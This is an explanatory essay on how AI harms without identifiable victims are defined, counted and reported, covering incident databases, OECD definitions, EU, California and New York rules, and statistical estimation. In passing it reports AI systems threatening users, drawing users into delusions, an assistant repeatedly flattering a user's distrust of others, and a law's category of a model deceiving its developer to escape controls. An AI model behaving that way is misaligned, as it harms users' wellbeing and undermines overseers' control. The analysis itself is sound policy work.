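# Counting AI harms that have no identifiable victim

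## What it means for a harm to have no identifiable victim

A harm has no identifiable victim when nobody can point to the particular person who suffers it. Regulators of air pollution, road traffic and medicines have dealt with such harms for decades. Artificial intelligence adds to them because one system can slightly change what happens to each of hundreds of millions of people. Writers on the subject usually distinguish identified victims from statistical victims. An identified victim is a particular person who others know has been harmed or is about to be. A statistical victim is one of the people in a population who, on the best estimate, will be harmed, though nobody can say who they will be.

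Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and each of them runs a one-in-a-million risk per year of dying because of it. Some might follow bad medical advice, and others might get encouragement in a moment of despair when they needed a doctor. About 100 deaths would be expected each year. Before the year begins, nobody can name the people who will die, and perhaps nobody can when it ends. At a death rate of eight per thousand, near the world average, some 800,000 of the users would die that year anyway. That total varies by hundreds from chance alone, so 100 extra deaths would be too few to notice. Most would look like ordinary suicides or heart attacks, with the chatbot as one possible cause among several.

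### Four ways a victim can be missing

The phrase "no identifiable victim" covers four situations, and a single harm can fit more than one of them.

Sometimes the victim is unknown only before the harm happens. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has long expected that one of its cars will be in a fatal crash. Its co-chief executive said in October 2025, "we don't say 'whether.' We say 'when,'" according to Futurism's *Waymo CEO Says Society Is Ready for One of Its Cars to Kill Someone*. Nobody could have known then who would die, but after such a crash the police would normally identify the victim within hours.

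We may never identify the people whom air pollution kills. Gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, power Colossus 2, an AI data center of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate that these turbines cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which turn into fine particles over several hours as the wind carries them, so only half of the estimated deaths fall within about 150 km of the site. The illnesses that kill these people also kill people who live nowhere near a turbine, so examining one body can't settle the cause. The estimate nearly doubled, to 8.5 deaths a year, when Qiang and colleagues used a more recent study of how particles affect American adults. *Health-Informed Computing* (2024), an assessment of how data centers affect public health, cites an estimate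 that outdoor air pollution caused 93,886 deaths in the United States in 2019, which also doesn't identify the people who died.

A harm can also have no identifiable victim when everyone it affects is listed in a customer database, because no one loses enough to notice. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the assistant keeps confirming the same story, and the user may slowly find other explanations harder to consider. The paper offers this as an illustration, not as evidence that assistants commonly do it, but points out that modest effects can matter a great deal when they persist or extend across a large population. Even a user who noticed might not object,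 because the loss looks too small to be worth challenging, which Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, calls the threshold problem. This kind of harm is called diffuse harm, a term that covers both small losses and small risks when they fall on many people.

Finally, the harm may fall on an institution. Smuha, who distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm, gives Cambridge Analytica as an example of the last. This political consulting firm used Facebook data to target voters with messages based on their psychological profiles. Even a complete list of those voters would not capture all of the harm, because people the firm never profiled also have an interest in a fair election. Societal harm in this sense is damage to a shared interest, and that damage is greater than the sum of individual losses.

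What kind of thing suffered a harm is a separate question from how much anyone knows about its identity. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and of what companies disclose about such risks, codes the two separately. A coder first decides whether the harm fell mainly on an individual, a group, a society, an organization, nature or some other living entity, and then marks that subject as named, described or unknown. Under these rules, a pedestrian whose name never reached the press is an individual of unknown identity. An electorate does not count as an individual, however well one can describe it.

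### Expected harm and exposure

The 100 deaths in the chatbot example are an expected harm. To work out an expected harm, one lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the severity of each by its probability, and adds up the products:

Expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + … + (pₙ × sₙ)

Here p is the probability of an outcome and s is its severity on some common scale. If severity is measured in deaths, each chatbot user adds one-millionth of an expected death, and 100 million users add 100. To put injuries, lost savings or a damaged election on the same scale, someone has to decide how many of them equal a death, which is a value judgment. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for ranking the harms of AI systems, defines risk more compactly, as the probability that a system will err, malfunction or be misused, multiplied by the expected impact of that event.

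Exposure is the number of people or interactions subject to a risk in a given period. If everyone runs the same risk, expected harm is exposure times the risk per person times the severity. For real AI systems, at least one of these numbers is often missing.

OpenAI's figures on suicidal users show how many people can be exposed to a possible harm. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people a week, as the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* notes. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Neither percentage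 measures harm, because these people were already in danger, for whatever reason. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may in rare cases respond wrongly to them, but the two figures don't show how many of them it made worse or how many it helped.

For medical advice, the position is roughly the reverse. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave simulated patients' cases to ChatGPT Health, a tool that advises the public on symptoms. It rated 52% of the true emergencies as less urgent than they were, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns of Safety Risks* (2026). This is a failure rate without a measure of exposure. Estimating the number of deaths would also require knowing how many users consult the tool during a real emergency, how many of them follow the advice, and how many of those die because they didn't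 get care earlier.

The number of people exposed also depends on which harm is being counted. Qiang and colleagues found that about 116,000 people live in a hotspot of nitrogen dioxide, itself a harmful gas, around the Southaven turbines. But the deaths they estimate come from fine particles, which spread much farther, so most of the people at risk from them live outside the hotspot. Counting only the 116,000 would greatly understate exposure to the particles.

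### Ex ante and ex post

At the start of the year, each of the chatbot's 100 million users faces a one-in-a-million risk of death, which most of them would probably accept for a tool they find useful. By the end of the year, about 100 of them have died and the others have lost nothing. We can judge a choice ex ante (Latin for "from before"), by each person's prospects beforehand, or ex post ("from after"), by how people actually fare.

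Measures that prevent harm can also be described in two ways. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, imagines a city of one million people in which cleaner air lowers each resident's risk of early death by one in 500,000, or 0.0002 percentage points. Across the city, the policy would save two lives on average. It is not obvious whether a city council should vote on it as a policy that saves two lives or as one that slightly reduces each resident's risk.

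People who benefit from such a measure are as hard to identify as people who suffer from its absence. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes across 270 million driverless miles than human drivers would have been, and infers that at least 841 people escaped injury. Nobody can identify these people because the crashes that would have injured them never happened.

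Two risks with the same expected harm can have very different outcomes. If each of the chatbot's 100 million users independently faces a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year. The actual count will nearly always lie between about 70 and 130, and a year without deaths is practically impossible. If the chatbot instead has a single hidden flaw with a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing all its users together, each user's risk and the expected harm are the same, but almost every year passes without a death. A probabilistic harm is one that may or may not happen and that can be described only by its probability and severity. Both versions of the chatbot pose such a harm to the individual user. For society, however, the first version causes a nearly certain loss, while the second creates a very small chance of catastrophe.

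A victim may remain unidentified even after the harm has occurred, as the turbines show. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in the psychology paper *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, call a victim determined once it is settled who the victim is, whether or not anyone learns the person's identity. The people who will die because of the turbines next year are still undetermined, while those who died last year are determined but remain unidentified. Anyone who thinks that known victims deserve special concern therefore has to say whether that concern depends on the victim being determined or on someone knowing who the victim is.

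### Schelling's contrast

The contrast between identified and statistical lives goes back to economist Thomas Schelling's essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), published in the papers of a Brookings Institution conference on public spending. The essay discusses how a government should judge programs that save lives.

Schelling begins by comparing two appeals for money. In the first, a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs an operation that costs thousands of dollars and will keep her alive until Christmas, and people mail in a flood of small donations. In the second, people hear that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will decline and cause "a barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths," and few of them weep or write a check. The contrast is more striking because the girl would gain only the months until Christmas, while the people whom better hospitals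 would save might live for decades.

When a small child named Jessica McClure fell into a well in Texas, strangers sent her family more than $700,000. Small and Loewenstein suggest that this money could have saved hundreds of children if it had been spent on preventive health care. They quote Schelling's remark that the death of a particular person stirs "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe, responsibility and religion," and that most of this disappears when the death is statistical.

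Banzhaf recounts that Schelling thought the worth of a human life was too "awesome" a question for economists, so he asked more narrowly what it is worth to lower the probability of death, and to whom. His answer to the second question was "to the people who may die." This led to the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction.

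None of this settles whether the girl should get the coins. Suppose the operator of the invented chatbot has money for only one of two measures. It could pay for a crisis team that would save one known user, whose messages show that she is in danger tonight, or it could change the model so that every user's yearly risk falls from 1 in a million to 0.9 in a million. The change would prevent about ten deaths a year and lower each user's risk by one in ten million. Doctors and health ministries face similar choices, and Kelleher (2013), in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, asks whether the case for prevention is weaker when it only slightly reduces risks that are already low.

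Anyone who records AI harms, estimates their size, puts a price on preventing them, hears a lawsuit about them or decides which to tackle first faces the question of when harms without an identifiable victim should count as much as harms to known people, and when they should count for less. The answer may differ among the four ways in which a victim can be missing. If nobody can prove what caused a particular death, the evidence is incomplete, but the death is just as serious. If each of a hundred million people loses something too slight to feel, it is uncertain whether those losses are harms at all, and whether any number of them could equal one death.

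## How incident databases and reporting rules decide what counts as harm

The main records of AI harms are collections of incident reports. Nonprofits and international bodies gather these reports in databases, and a few governments have begun to require companies to file them. An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system is linked to harm. The people who run these schemes disagree about whether the harm must already have happened and how precisely a report must identify who suffered it.

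### The four elements of an AI harm

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sets out one of the most explicit tests for AI harm. The test is based on a year of annotating about 100 incidents and requires four elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link that can be drawn between the harm and the system's behavior. If any element is missing, the incident does not count as an AI harm.

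In this framework, the entity that is or could be harmed can be a person, a group, a company, a place or the natural environment. A harm event is one in which harm occurred, while a harm issue is one in which it did not occur but reasonably could have. For example, if a self-driving car fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle, the failure is a harm event if the car hits a pedestrian and a harm issue if the junction is empty, because the same failure could hurt someone another day. The framework can therefore count a harm with no victim, but only if the harm is potential.

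Hoffmann and Frase let each user of the framework define "AI system," and their own definition leaves out rule-based and statistical formulas. For decades, American hospitals used one such formula, an equation for kidney function that understated the risk to African-American patients and probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people. They accept that the equation is directly linked to harm, but they don't count it as AI.

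Hoffmann and Frase also adapted the framework to the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. In this version, the standard for the harmed entity depends on the type of harm. Tangible harm, such as injury, financial loss or damage to property, must affect a "specific and potentially identifiable entity." Patients misdiagnosed by a faulty diagnostic tool at a particular hospital would qualify, since someone could look up their names. Intangible harm, such as discrimination or hateful content, needs only a "characterizable" entity, meaning a group that can be described by a shared trait or experience. They give the example of Google's advertising system, which showed ads for criminal-record checks more often when people searched for names that suggested a Black person. The people affected belong to a describable group, even though nobody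 has a list of them.

The standard is lower for intangible harm because discrimination and harmful content usually affect groups. Oddly, this combination of standards excludes statistical victims of tangible harm. The 100 yearly deaths in the chatbot example are clearly a tangible harm, since even "a reduction in lifespan" counts as one. But nobody can pick those 100 people out from the 800,000 or so users who die that year, so they are not even potentially identifiable, and their deaths fail the test. A biased advertisement passes because its targets can be described.

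Most of the 100 million users faced a risk, so an annotator would have to enter the case as a harm issue, which is defined as a harm that did not occur. This would be true even if the annotator treated the whole body of users, all of whom have accounts, as the entity.

### What the direct-link test does to harms that show up only in totals

The third element, the direct link, requires a clear chain of events from the AI system to a harm that would not have occurred without the AI's behavior. The AI need not be the only cause. Hoffmann and Frase do not count the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train into a wall in Delhi as an AI harm, because staff had failed to set the brakes after maintenance. They do count the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Arizona, because the software of Uber's self-driving car was slow to recognize a person crossing outside a crosswalk.

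Both cases involve a single event that investigators could reconstruct. Now suppose that, over ten years, 50,000 users of the invented chatbot die of heart attacks soon after asking it about chest pain. Records of similar people who did not use it lead researchers to expect 49,000 such deaths. The extra 1,000 are far more than chance would produce, since a total of this size normally varies by a few hundred. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, the probability that the chatbot made the difference in any one of them is

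1,000 ÷ 50,000 = 2%

An annotator who asks whether each death would have happened without the chatbot has to answer "probably yes" 50,000 times. This rounds each 2% chance that the death depended on the chatbot down to zero, so the database records no AI harms, although the best estimate for all 50,000 deaths is 1,000. Counting each death as one-fiftieth of an AI-caused death would give the right total, but none of the databases discussed here accepts a fraction of an incident.

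Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed an eight-step procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and tried it on ten documented cases in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. One was psychological harm from long use of chatbots. They found that for a single interaction, nobody could tell whether the harm would have occurred without the AI. The case got through only because the procedure lets assessors group interactions with a shared cause and judge the group.

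The requirement of a direct link also rules out the deaths from the gas turbines in Southaven, for a different reason. Under the CSET framework, "the AI functionality itself must be linked to the harm," so it is not enough for AI to be part of a larger system that does harm. The turbines would emit the same pollution if the data center they power did some other kind of computing.

### Incidents and issues in the AI Incident Database

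The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Two years later it held more than 300 incidents, along with a backlog of reports that described a danger but no harmful event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed a second tier for these reports. They define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated," and an issue as an alleged harm "that has yet to occur or be detected." They took the idea from computer security, where specialists list known weaknesses in software separately from the break-ins they make possible.

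McGregor and colleagues' main example is facial recognition at checkpoints. The database had received at least nine reports about systems that Israeli security forces used on Palestinians. The editors had not accepted any as incidents and were waiting for "a known misidentification of a Palestinian." McGregor and colleagues also considered treating the mere presence of the system as a harm to Palestinians' privacy and to their right not to suffer discrimination. But Palestinians might also argue that the checkpoint's human operators would go on harming them without the cameras. The harm would then not depend on the AI, and the reports could fail the database's causal test. Classifying the reports as issues at least kept them on record.

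It is unclear how much a known misidentification would add. If the system made one mistake in every thousand scans and scanned 10,000 people a day (both numbers are invented), it would misidentify about ten people a day, and this would be almost certain before any of them came forward. A documented case would still help confirm that the error rate measured elsewhere holds at the checkpoint, and it would show what happens to a person the system misidentifies.

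The phrase "yet to occur or be detected" covers both cases where nobody has been hurt and cases where people have been hurt but nobody has noticed, as with the chatbot's users. The second tier accepts statistical deaths, but it groups them with untried attacks that researchers have shown to be possible.

The editors' current rules keep both tiers. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, whose second version is dated October 1, tell editors to ask five questions about a report:

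1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can one identify an AI system?
3. Did that system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
5. Does at least one source support the essentials?

Atherton and McGregor write that "a general risk, trend, or criticism is not enough" to count as an incident. If a source presents only aggregate risk or a statistical disparity, they say editors should treat it as an issue "until the underlying incidents can be resolved." They also warn against using scale as a substitute for harm. Thousands of complaints that a chatbot is offline do not make an incident unless the outage did real damage to someone.

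These rules do not require a named victim. Atherton and McGregor prefer a label such as "elderly scam victims" when the name adds nothing, and they allow the harmed party to be an institution or a social system. An influence campaign with known operators and a known period can be an incident even if nobody can name a voter it misled. Societal harm can therefore enter the database if it occurs as a bounded episode. Small risks spread over many users usually don't take that form, and neither do slow changes, such as those in someone whose assistant keeps confirming that other people cannot be trusted.

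The database records allegations without ruling on whether they are true, so one credible news report about one user can be enough for an incident, while a careful study of a million users may produce only an issue. Atherton and McGregor call the database weakest when people treat it as a complete statistical census, and they warn that a lack of records does not show a lack of incidents.

Later tools that use incident data inherit this choice. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a large language model to rate the severity of every incident in the database in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. MIT states that the scale rates individual incidents and so "does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events," and gives job loss as an example. Harm indices based on incident data start from the same records.

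### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, mainly distinguishes between actual and potential harm. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The paper uses the term "AI hazard" for something that has not led to an incident but plausibly could.

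This wording makes it much easier to count harm without an identifiable victim. Perset and Aranda explain that it includes "series of events" partly because small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. They list society among what can be harmed, and they classify damage to democratic processes as harm to infrastructure in some countries and to communities in others. The Southaven turbines could also count, because the wording covers harm to which AI leads "indirectly", while CSET requires the AI's own functioning to cause the damage.

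Perset and Aranda also count AI-related risks as hazards if they could lead to incidents. A rise in the risk to a population with no known case is therefore a hazard, and a serious one if the possible outcome is death.

The OECD's reporting form would accept such a report. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 fields, of which seven are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's role, the person submitting the report, the supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, who was affected and the size of the harm are all optional, and one possible answer for who was affected is "general public." A form about the chatbot could therefore be complete without including the number 100.

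No country has to use the form, however. The OECD's monitor has collected its cases from news media. The AI Incident Database also relies heavily on the press, and Hoffmann and Frase suspect that it contains too many of the harms that make good news stories.

Gomez and colleagues object that "hazard" is the wrong word for a harm that is already happening. They use "standing conditions" for low-severity harms that continue across a large population with no clear beginning or end. By their reasoning, the chatbot is a hazard on the day before its launch. If it is still listed as a hazard a year later, when it has killed about 100 people, its entry would describe the harm as something that might happen.

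### What companies must report by law

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory reporting of incidents with general-purpose AI (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). California and New York have since passed their own laws.

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following: a person's death or serious harm to a person's health; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. Gomez and colleagues point out that all of these require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. A company that learned only that its users' risk of death had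 doubled would therefore not have to report it under this definition.

The position is less clear once people have died. The phrase "the death of a person" does not require the person to be named, and "indirectly" is a broad word, so a regulator might accept a good statistical study as proof that a malfunction had led to deaths. But Gomez and colleagues read the reporting duty in Article 73 as applying to separate events, and it is hard to say when the chatbot's incident happened.

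Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and medical devices. An amendment has postponed the Act's duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models are subject to separate provisions, detailed in a code of practice. Companies that sign the code also agree to assess and reduce systemic risks, including large-scale manipulation. A regulator may therefore learn of some risks to whole populations through a risk assessment, without an incident report.

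*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) has a narrower stated purpose. Its findings concern potential catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable ones. The law has been in force since January 2026. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* summarizes. The reportable events are tampering with a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if harm follows, a catastrophic risk that materializes, a loss of control that hurts someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls.

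The chatbot's 100 deaths are none of these. They exceed the 50 deaths or serious injuries that the law requires for a catastrophe, but those must come from a single incident, and these deaths come from separate conversations throughout the year. Gomez and colleagues find no provision in the law for adding such cases together. The California State Assembly's bill analysis also lists an exclusion for information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, which would cover a lot of bad medical advice.

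California counts a rise in risk without a known victim in one situation, when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The developer must report this even if nobody has been hurt. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, also refers to reports on assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models. The law thus places more weight on a very small chance that a flaw kills every user at once than on a near certainty that about 100 users die separately, even when the expected harm is the same.

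New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). If New York's officials interpret "critical safety incident" as California defines it, the chatbot's statistical deaths will go unreported in New York too.

The table compares two findings about the chatbot. In the first, researchers estimate that it causes 100 deaths a year but do not know of any particular case. In the second, one user's family can show that the user died after following the chatbot's advice.

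| Rule | Estimate of 100 deaths a year, no known case | One known death |
|---|---|---|
| CSET framework, general form | Harm issue | Harm event |
| CSET version for the AI Incident Database | At most a harm issue | Harm event |
| AI Incident Database | Issue | Incident |
| MIT tracker | No rating | Severity rating |
| OECD definitions | Serious hazard | Serious incident |
| EU AI Act | Risk alone is not reportable; deaths shown by a study are arguable | Serious incident, reportable if the duty covers the system |
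| California SB 53 | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable |

### Watching rates as well as events

Banks and their regulators already deal with fraud that occurs every day, so a bank compares its losses with a baseline and issues an alert when they pass an agreed limit. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for AI and call it tolerance-based monitoring. Developers would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and report sudden spikes, sustained increases or the crossing of a set threshold. EU rules on computer failures in finance already require firms to combine incidents with the same root cause, and they use thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients.

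Gomez and colleagues support the proposal with OpenAI's estimate that roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of a mental-health emergency, and they describe such conditions as harms that have already occurred. But the estimate, like OpenAI's figures on suicidal users, does not measure harm. Their test also depended on judgment. Escalation normally requires a case to reach the second-highest level of severity in at least one category. They report that the psychological-harm case did not reach that level in any category when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions, yet they record it as one that their procedure would escalate.

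This kind of monitoring has another weakness if the alarm depends on change. If a chatbot has caused 100 deaths a year since its launch, its baseline is 100 deaths a year, and a steady rate would never set off the alarm. A fixed limit would avoid this, but someone would have to decide how many deaths are tolerable. Because 100 extra deaths can't be detected among 800,000, the monitor would also have to track a substitute measure, such as the share of emergencies in which the chatbot tells people to wait.

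### Should a report need a concrete case?

There is good reason to require an identifiable victim, because other people can then check that the harm occurred. Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible from intangible harm largely because a third party can confirm a tangible harm, such as a broken arm, after the fact. An estimate of statistical deaths, such as the one for the Southaven turbines, depends on the model used to produce it.

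People also agree more easily about concrete cases. CSET's annotators identified deaths more consistently than any other harm and disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one incident, a Scottish soccer club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the match. Some people would call this a disappointment, and others might say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. Two annotators classify each incident independently, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, but the results still depend heavily on the definition of harm. Of 43 incidents they marked as unequal treatment by race, 37 met CSET's definition of AI harm.

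A company can also respond to a concrete case by looking up the conversation, disputing the facts or compensating the family. Requiring a concrete case keeps out speculation, which would otherwise be easy to submit. If estimates counted as incidents, two research groups with different models could enter the same deaths twice, and a group with a weak model could enter deaths that never happened.

Many people apply a similar standard to AI policy in general. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a group of 17 researchers who argue that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. It also quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject attempts to put a probability on catastrophe from human-level AI because there are no past data to calibrate such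 estimates.

Casper and colleagues reply that such a standard favors some harms over others, because some are much easier to document. Their example is bias in language models. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, and anyone can spot such a statement. The same model may still associate the group with worse words and ideas, which researchers can detect only by comparing many outputs. Someone who acts only on what is easy to demonstrate will deal with the first kind of bias and neglect the second. Companies also control much of the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong.

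Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it and includes duties to document and report. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a reporting duty, since the reports would supply the missing evidence. A regulator that accepts only proven cases will not hear about the harms that are hardest to prove.

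Casper and colleagues make a persuasive case that the present rules undercount harms, but they argue mostly from examples and from the history of industries such as tobacco, and do not measure how many harms the rules miss. The practical objections also remain. Somebody still has to read the reports, and McGregor and colleagues were already worried in 2022 that a separate entry for every event would overwhelm their editors.

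What gets reported depends heavily on what the reports are for. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries and found that a system can serve learning or accountability but rarely both, because people who fear a fine are less willing to volunteer information. Pesticides, which can harm both users and distant consumers, have a large reporting network that includes farm workers, doctors, poison control centers and state governments. Their combined reports can reveal a pattern of harm that none of them sees in full.

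A regulator that wants to punish the chatbot's operator has good reason to wait for the family with the saved conversation. If it wants to know whether the chatbot is dangerous, it should also accept the estimate of 100 deaths, along with the method used and the number of users exposed. It doesn't need to decide first whether anyone was at fault.

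## Estimating how many people are harmed when none can be named

An estimate such as 100 deaths a year depends on a probability, and a probability always refers to some event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives the example of a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. This could mean that rain fell at some point on 40% of similar past days, or that it will rain for about 40% of the day. On the second reading, rain at some point is almost certain.

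The same ambiguity affects AI. The chance that a particular conversation harms someone is usually tiny, but the chance that some conversation does so during the year can be close to 100%, because it builds up over all the users and all the days. If each of n interactions independently has a probability p of causing harm, the probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here 1 − p is the chance that one interaction does no harm, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that none of n interactions does.

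Suppose each of the invented chatbot's 100 million users sends it 1,000 messages a year. That makes 100 billion interactions, and 100 deaths among them means p is one in a billion.

| Event | Interactions | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| This interaction causes a death | 1 | 1 in a billion |
| This user dies because of the chatbot this year | 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Some user dies because of it today | 274 million | 24% |
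| Some user dies because of it this week | 1.9 billion | 85% |
| Some user dies because of it this year | 100 billion | Practically 100% |

The chatbot's operator could truthfully quote the first row and a critic could quote the last, but neither figure gives the number of deaths. The last figure is especially uninformative, since it would be practically 100% whether the chatbot killed 100 people a year or 10,000.

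The expected number of deaths, n × p, is more useful because it is 100 a year however one divides up the interactions. Unlike the formula above, it also stays correct when the interactions aren't independent, as with the hidden flaw that could kill all the users at once.

### Risk hacking

Gasiola and colleagues worry that companies will engage in "risk hacking," choosing whichever interpretation of risk gets them lighter rules. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but the European Commission has not set a specific method for calculating it. A company whose system falls under one of the Act's listed high-risk uses can still avoid most of the duties if it judges that the system poses no significant risk, so it gains from a low estimate. Gasiola and colleagues think severity is assessed first under the Act, but even then a very low probability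 can move a system to a lighter category.

A company can get a low estimate of harm by collecting little data. If it estimates the probability of harm as the share of observed interactions that caused harm, and it has observed no harmful ones, its estimate is zero. Multiplying zero by any severity gives zero, so the system appears to pose no risk. A company that keeps few records is more likely to get this result than one that looks carefully.

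Gasiola and colleagues describe an incentive but do not document any company acting on it. Companies can also have little data for innocent reasons. Measuring a rare harm may mean going through billions of logged messages, which small companies can hardly afford, and some of the most serious harms have never happened. Gasiola and colleagues recommend that regulators require estimates under several interpretations of probability, including one that uses the upper end of the range consistent with the data.

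### What zero observed cases can show

Statisticians have a simple rule for finding that upper end when nobody has observed the harm. Suppose that an assessor checks n independent interactions and finds no harm in any of them. The probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor then asks how large p could be before a clean record became surprising, meaning that it would occur less than 5% of the time:

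(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If no harm is found in n interactions, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Finding no harm in a million interactions therefore gives an upper bound of about three in a million. For a service that handles a billion interactions a day, that result is compatible with anything from zero to about 3,000 harmful events a day.

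The invented chatbot has a one-in-a-billion risk of causing a death per interaction, so an assessor who checked a million interactions would find no deaths 99.9% of the time. To bring the upper bound down to the true risk, the assessor would have to check three billion interactions and find no deaths.

A regulator who judged companies by the upper bound on their rate of harm would reverse the incentive to collect little data. Suppose one company checks 1,000 conversations and finds no harm, while another checks a million and finds one harmful case. The first company has the lower observed rate, at zero compared with one in a million. But its upper bound is 3,000 in a million, compared with about 4.7 in a million for the second, so the company that checked more conversations gets the better result even though it found a case.

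The rule works only if the assessor would have noticed the harm and if the checked interactions resemble the rest. Neither assumption is safe for chatbots. A user who dies stops writing, as does one who loses interest. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that when ChatGPT began to draw some users into delusions, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The absence of such cases from their files was therefore no evidence of how common they were. Searching also takes staff, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has millions of messages to go through and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

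### Excess cases and the attributable fraction

Epidemiologists often count victims they cannot name. They compare people who were exposed to something, such as asbestos, with similar people who were not. The relative risk, or RR, is the rate of an illness in the exposed group divided by the rate in the unexposed group. The excess cases are those beyond the number that the exposed group would have had at the unexposed group's rate. The attributable fraction is the share of the exposed group's cases that are excess:

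Attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose 10 million people use a companion chatbot heavily, and 3,000 of them are admitted to hospital with a first episode of psychosis in a year. Among 10 million similar people who don't use it, 2,000 are. (These numbers are invented.) The relative risk is 3,000 ÷ 2,000 = 1.5, and there are 1,000 excess cases. The attributable fraction is (1.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5, or one third.

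If the two groups are alike, the chatbot caused about 1,000 of the 3,000 cases. A doctor who knows nothing else about one of the 3,000 patients should therefore put the chance that the chatbot caused that patient's illness at one in three. As with the chatbot users who died of heart attacks, blaming the chatbot for any single case would probably be a mistake, even though it made about 1,000 people ill.

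If the relative risk is exactly 2, the exposed group has twice as many cases as it would otherwise have had, so half of them are excess. Below 2, less than half are excess, and any single case is more likely than not to have another cause. Some courts have therefore treated a relative risk of 2 as a threshold for proof. The 2% in the heart attack example is an attributable fraction, from a relative risk of 1.02.

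The attributable fraction can mislead if a product helps some people and harms others. Suppose the companion chatbot causes 1,500 cases of psychosis and prevents 500 by persuading people to see a doctor early. The excess is still 1,000 of the 3,000 cases that occurred, or a third, but the chatbot caused half of them. The net figure is right for deciding whether the product does more harm than good, but it understates the number of people with a grievance.

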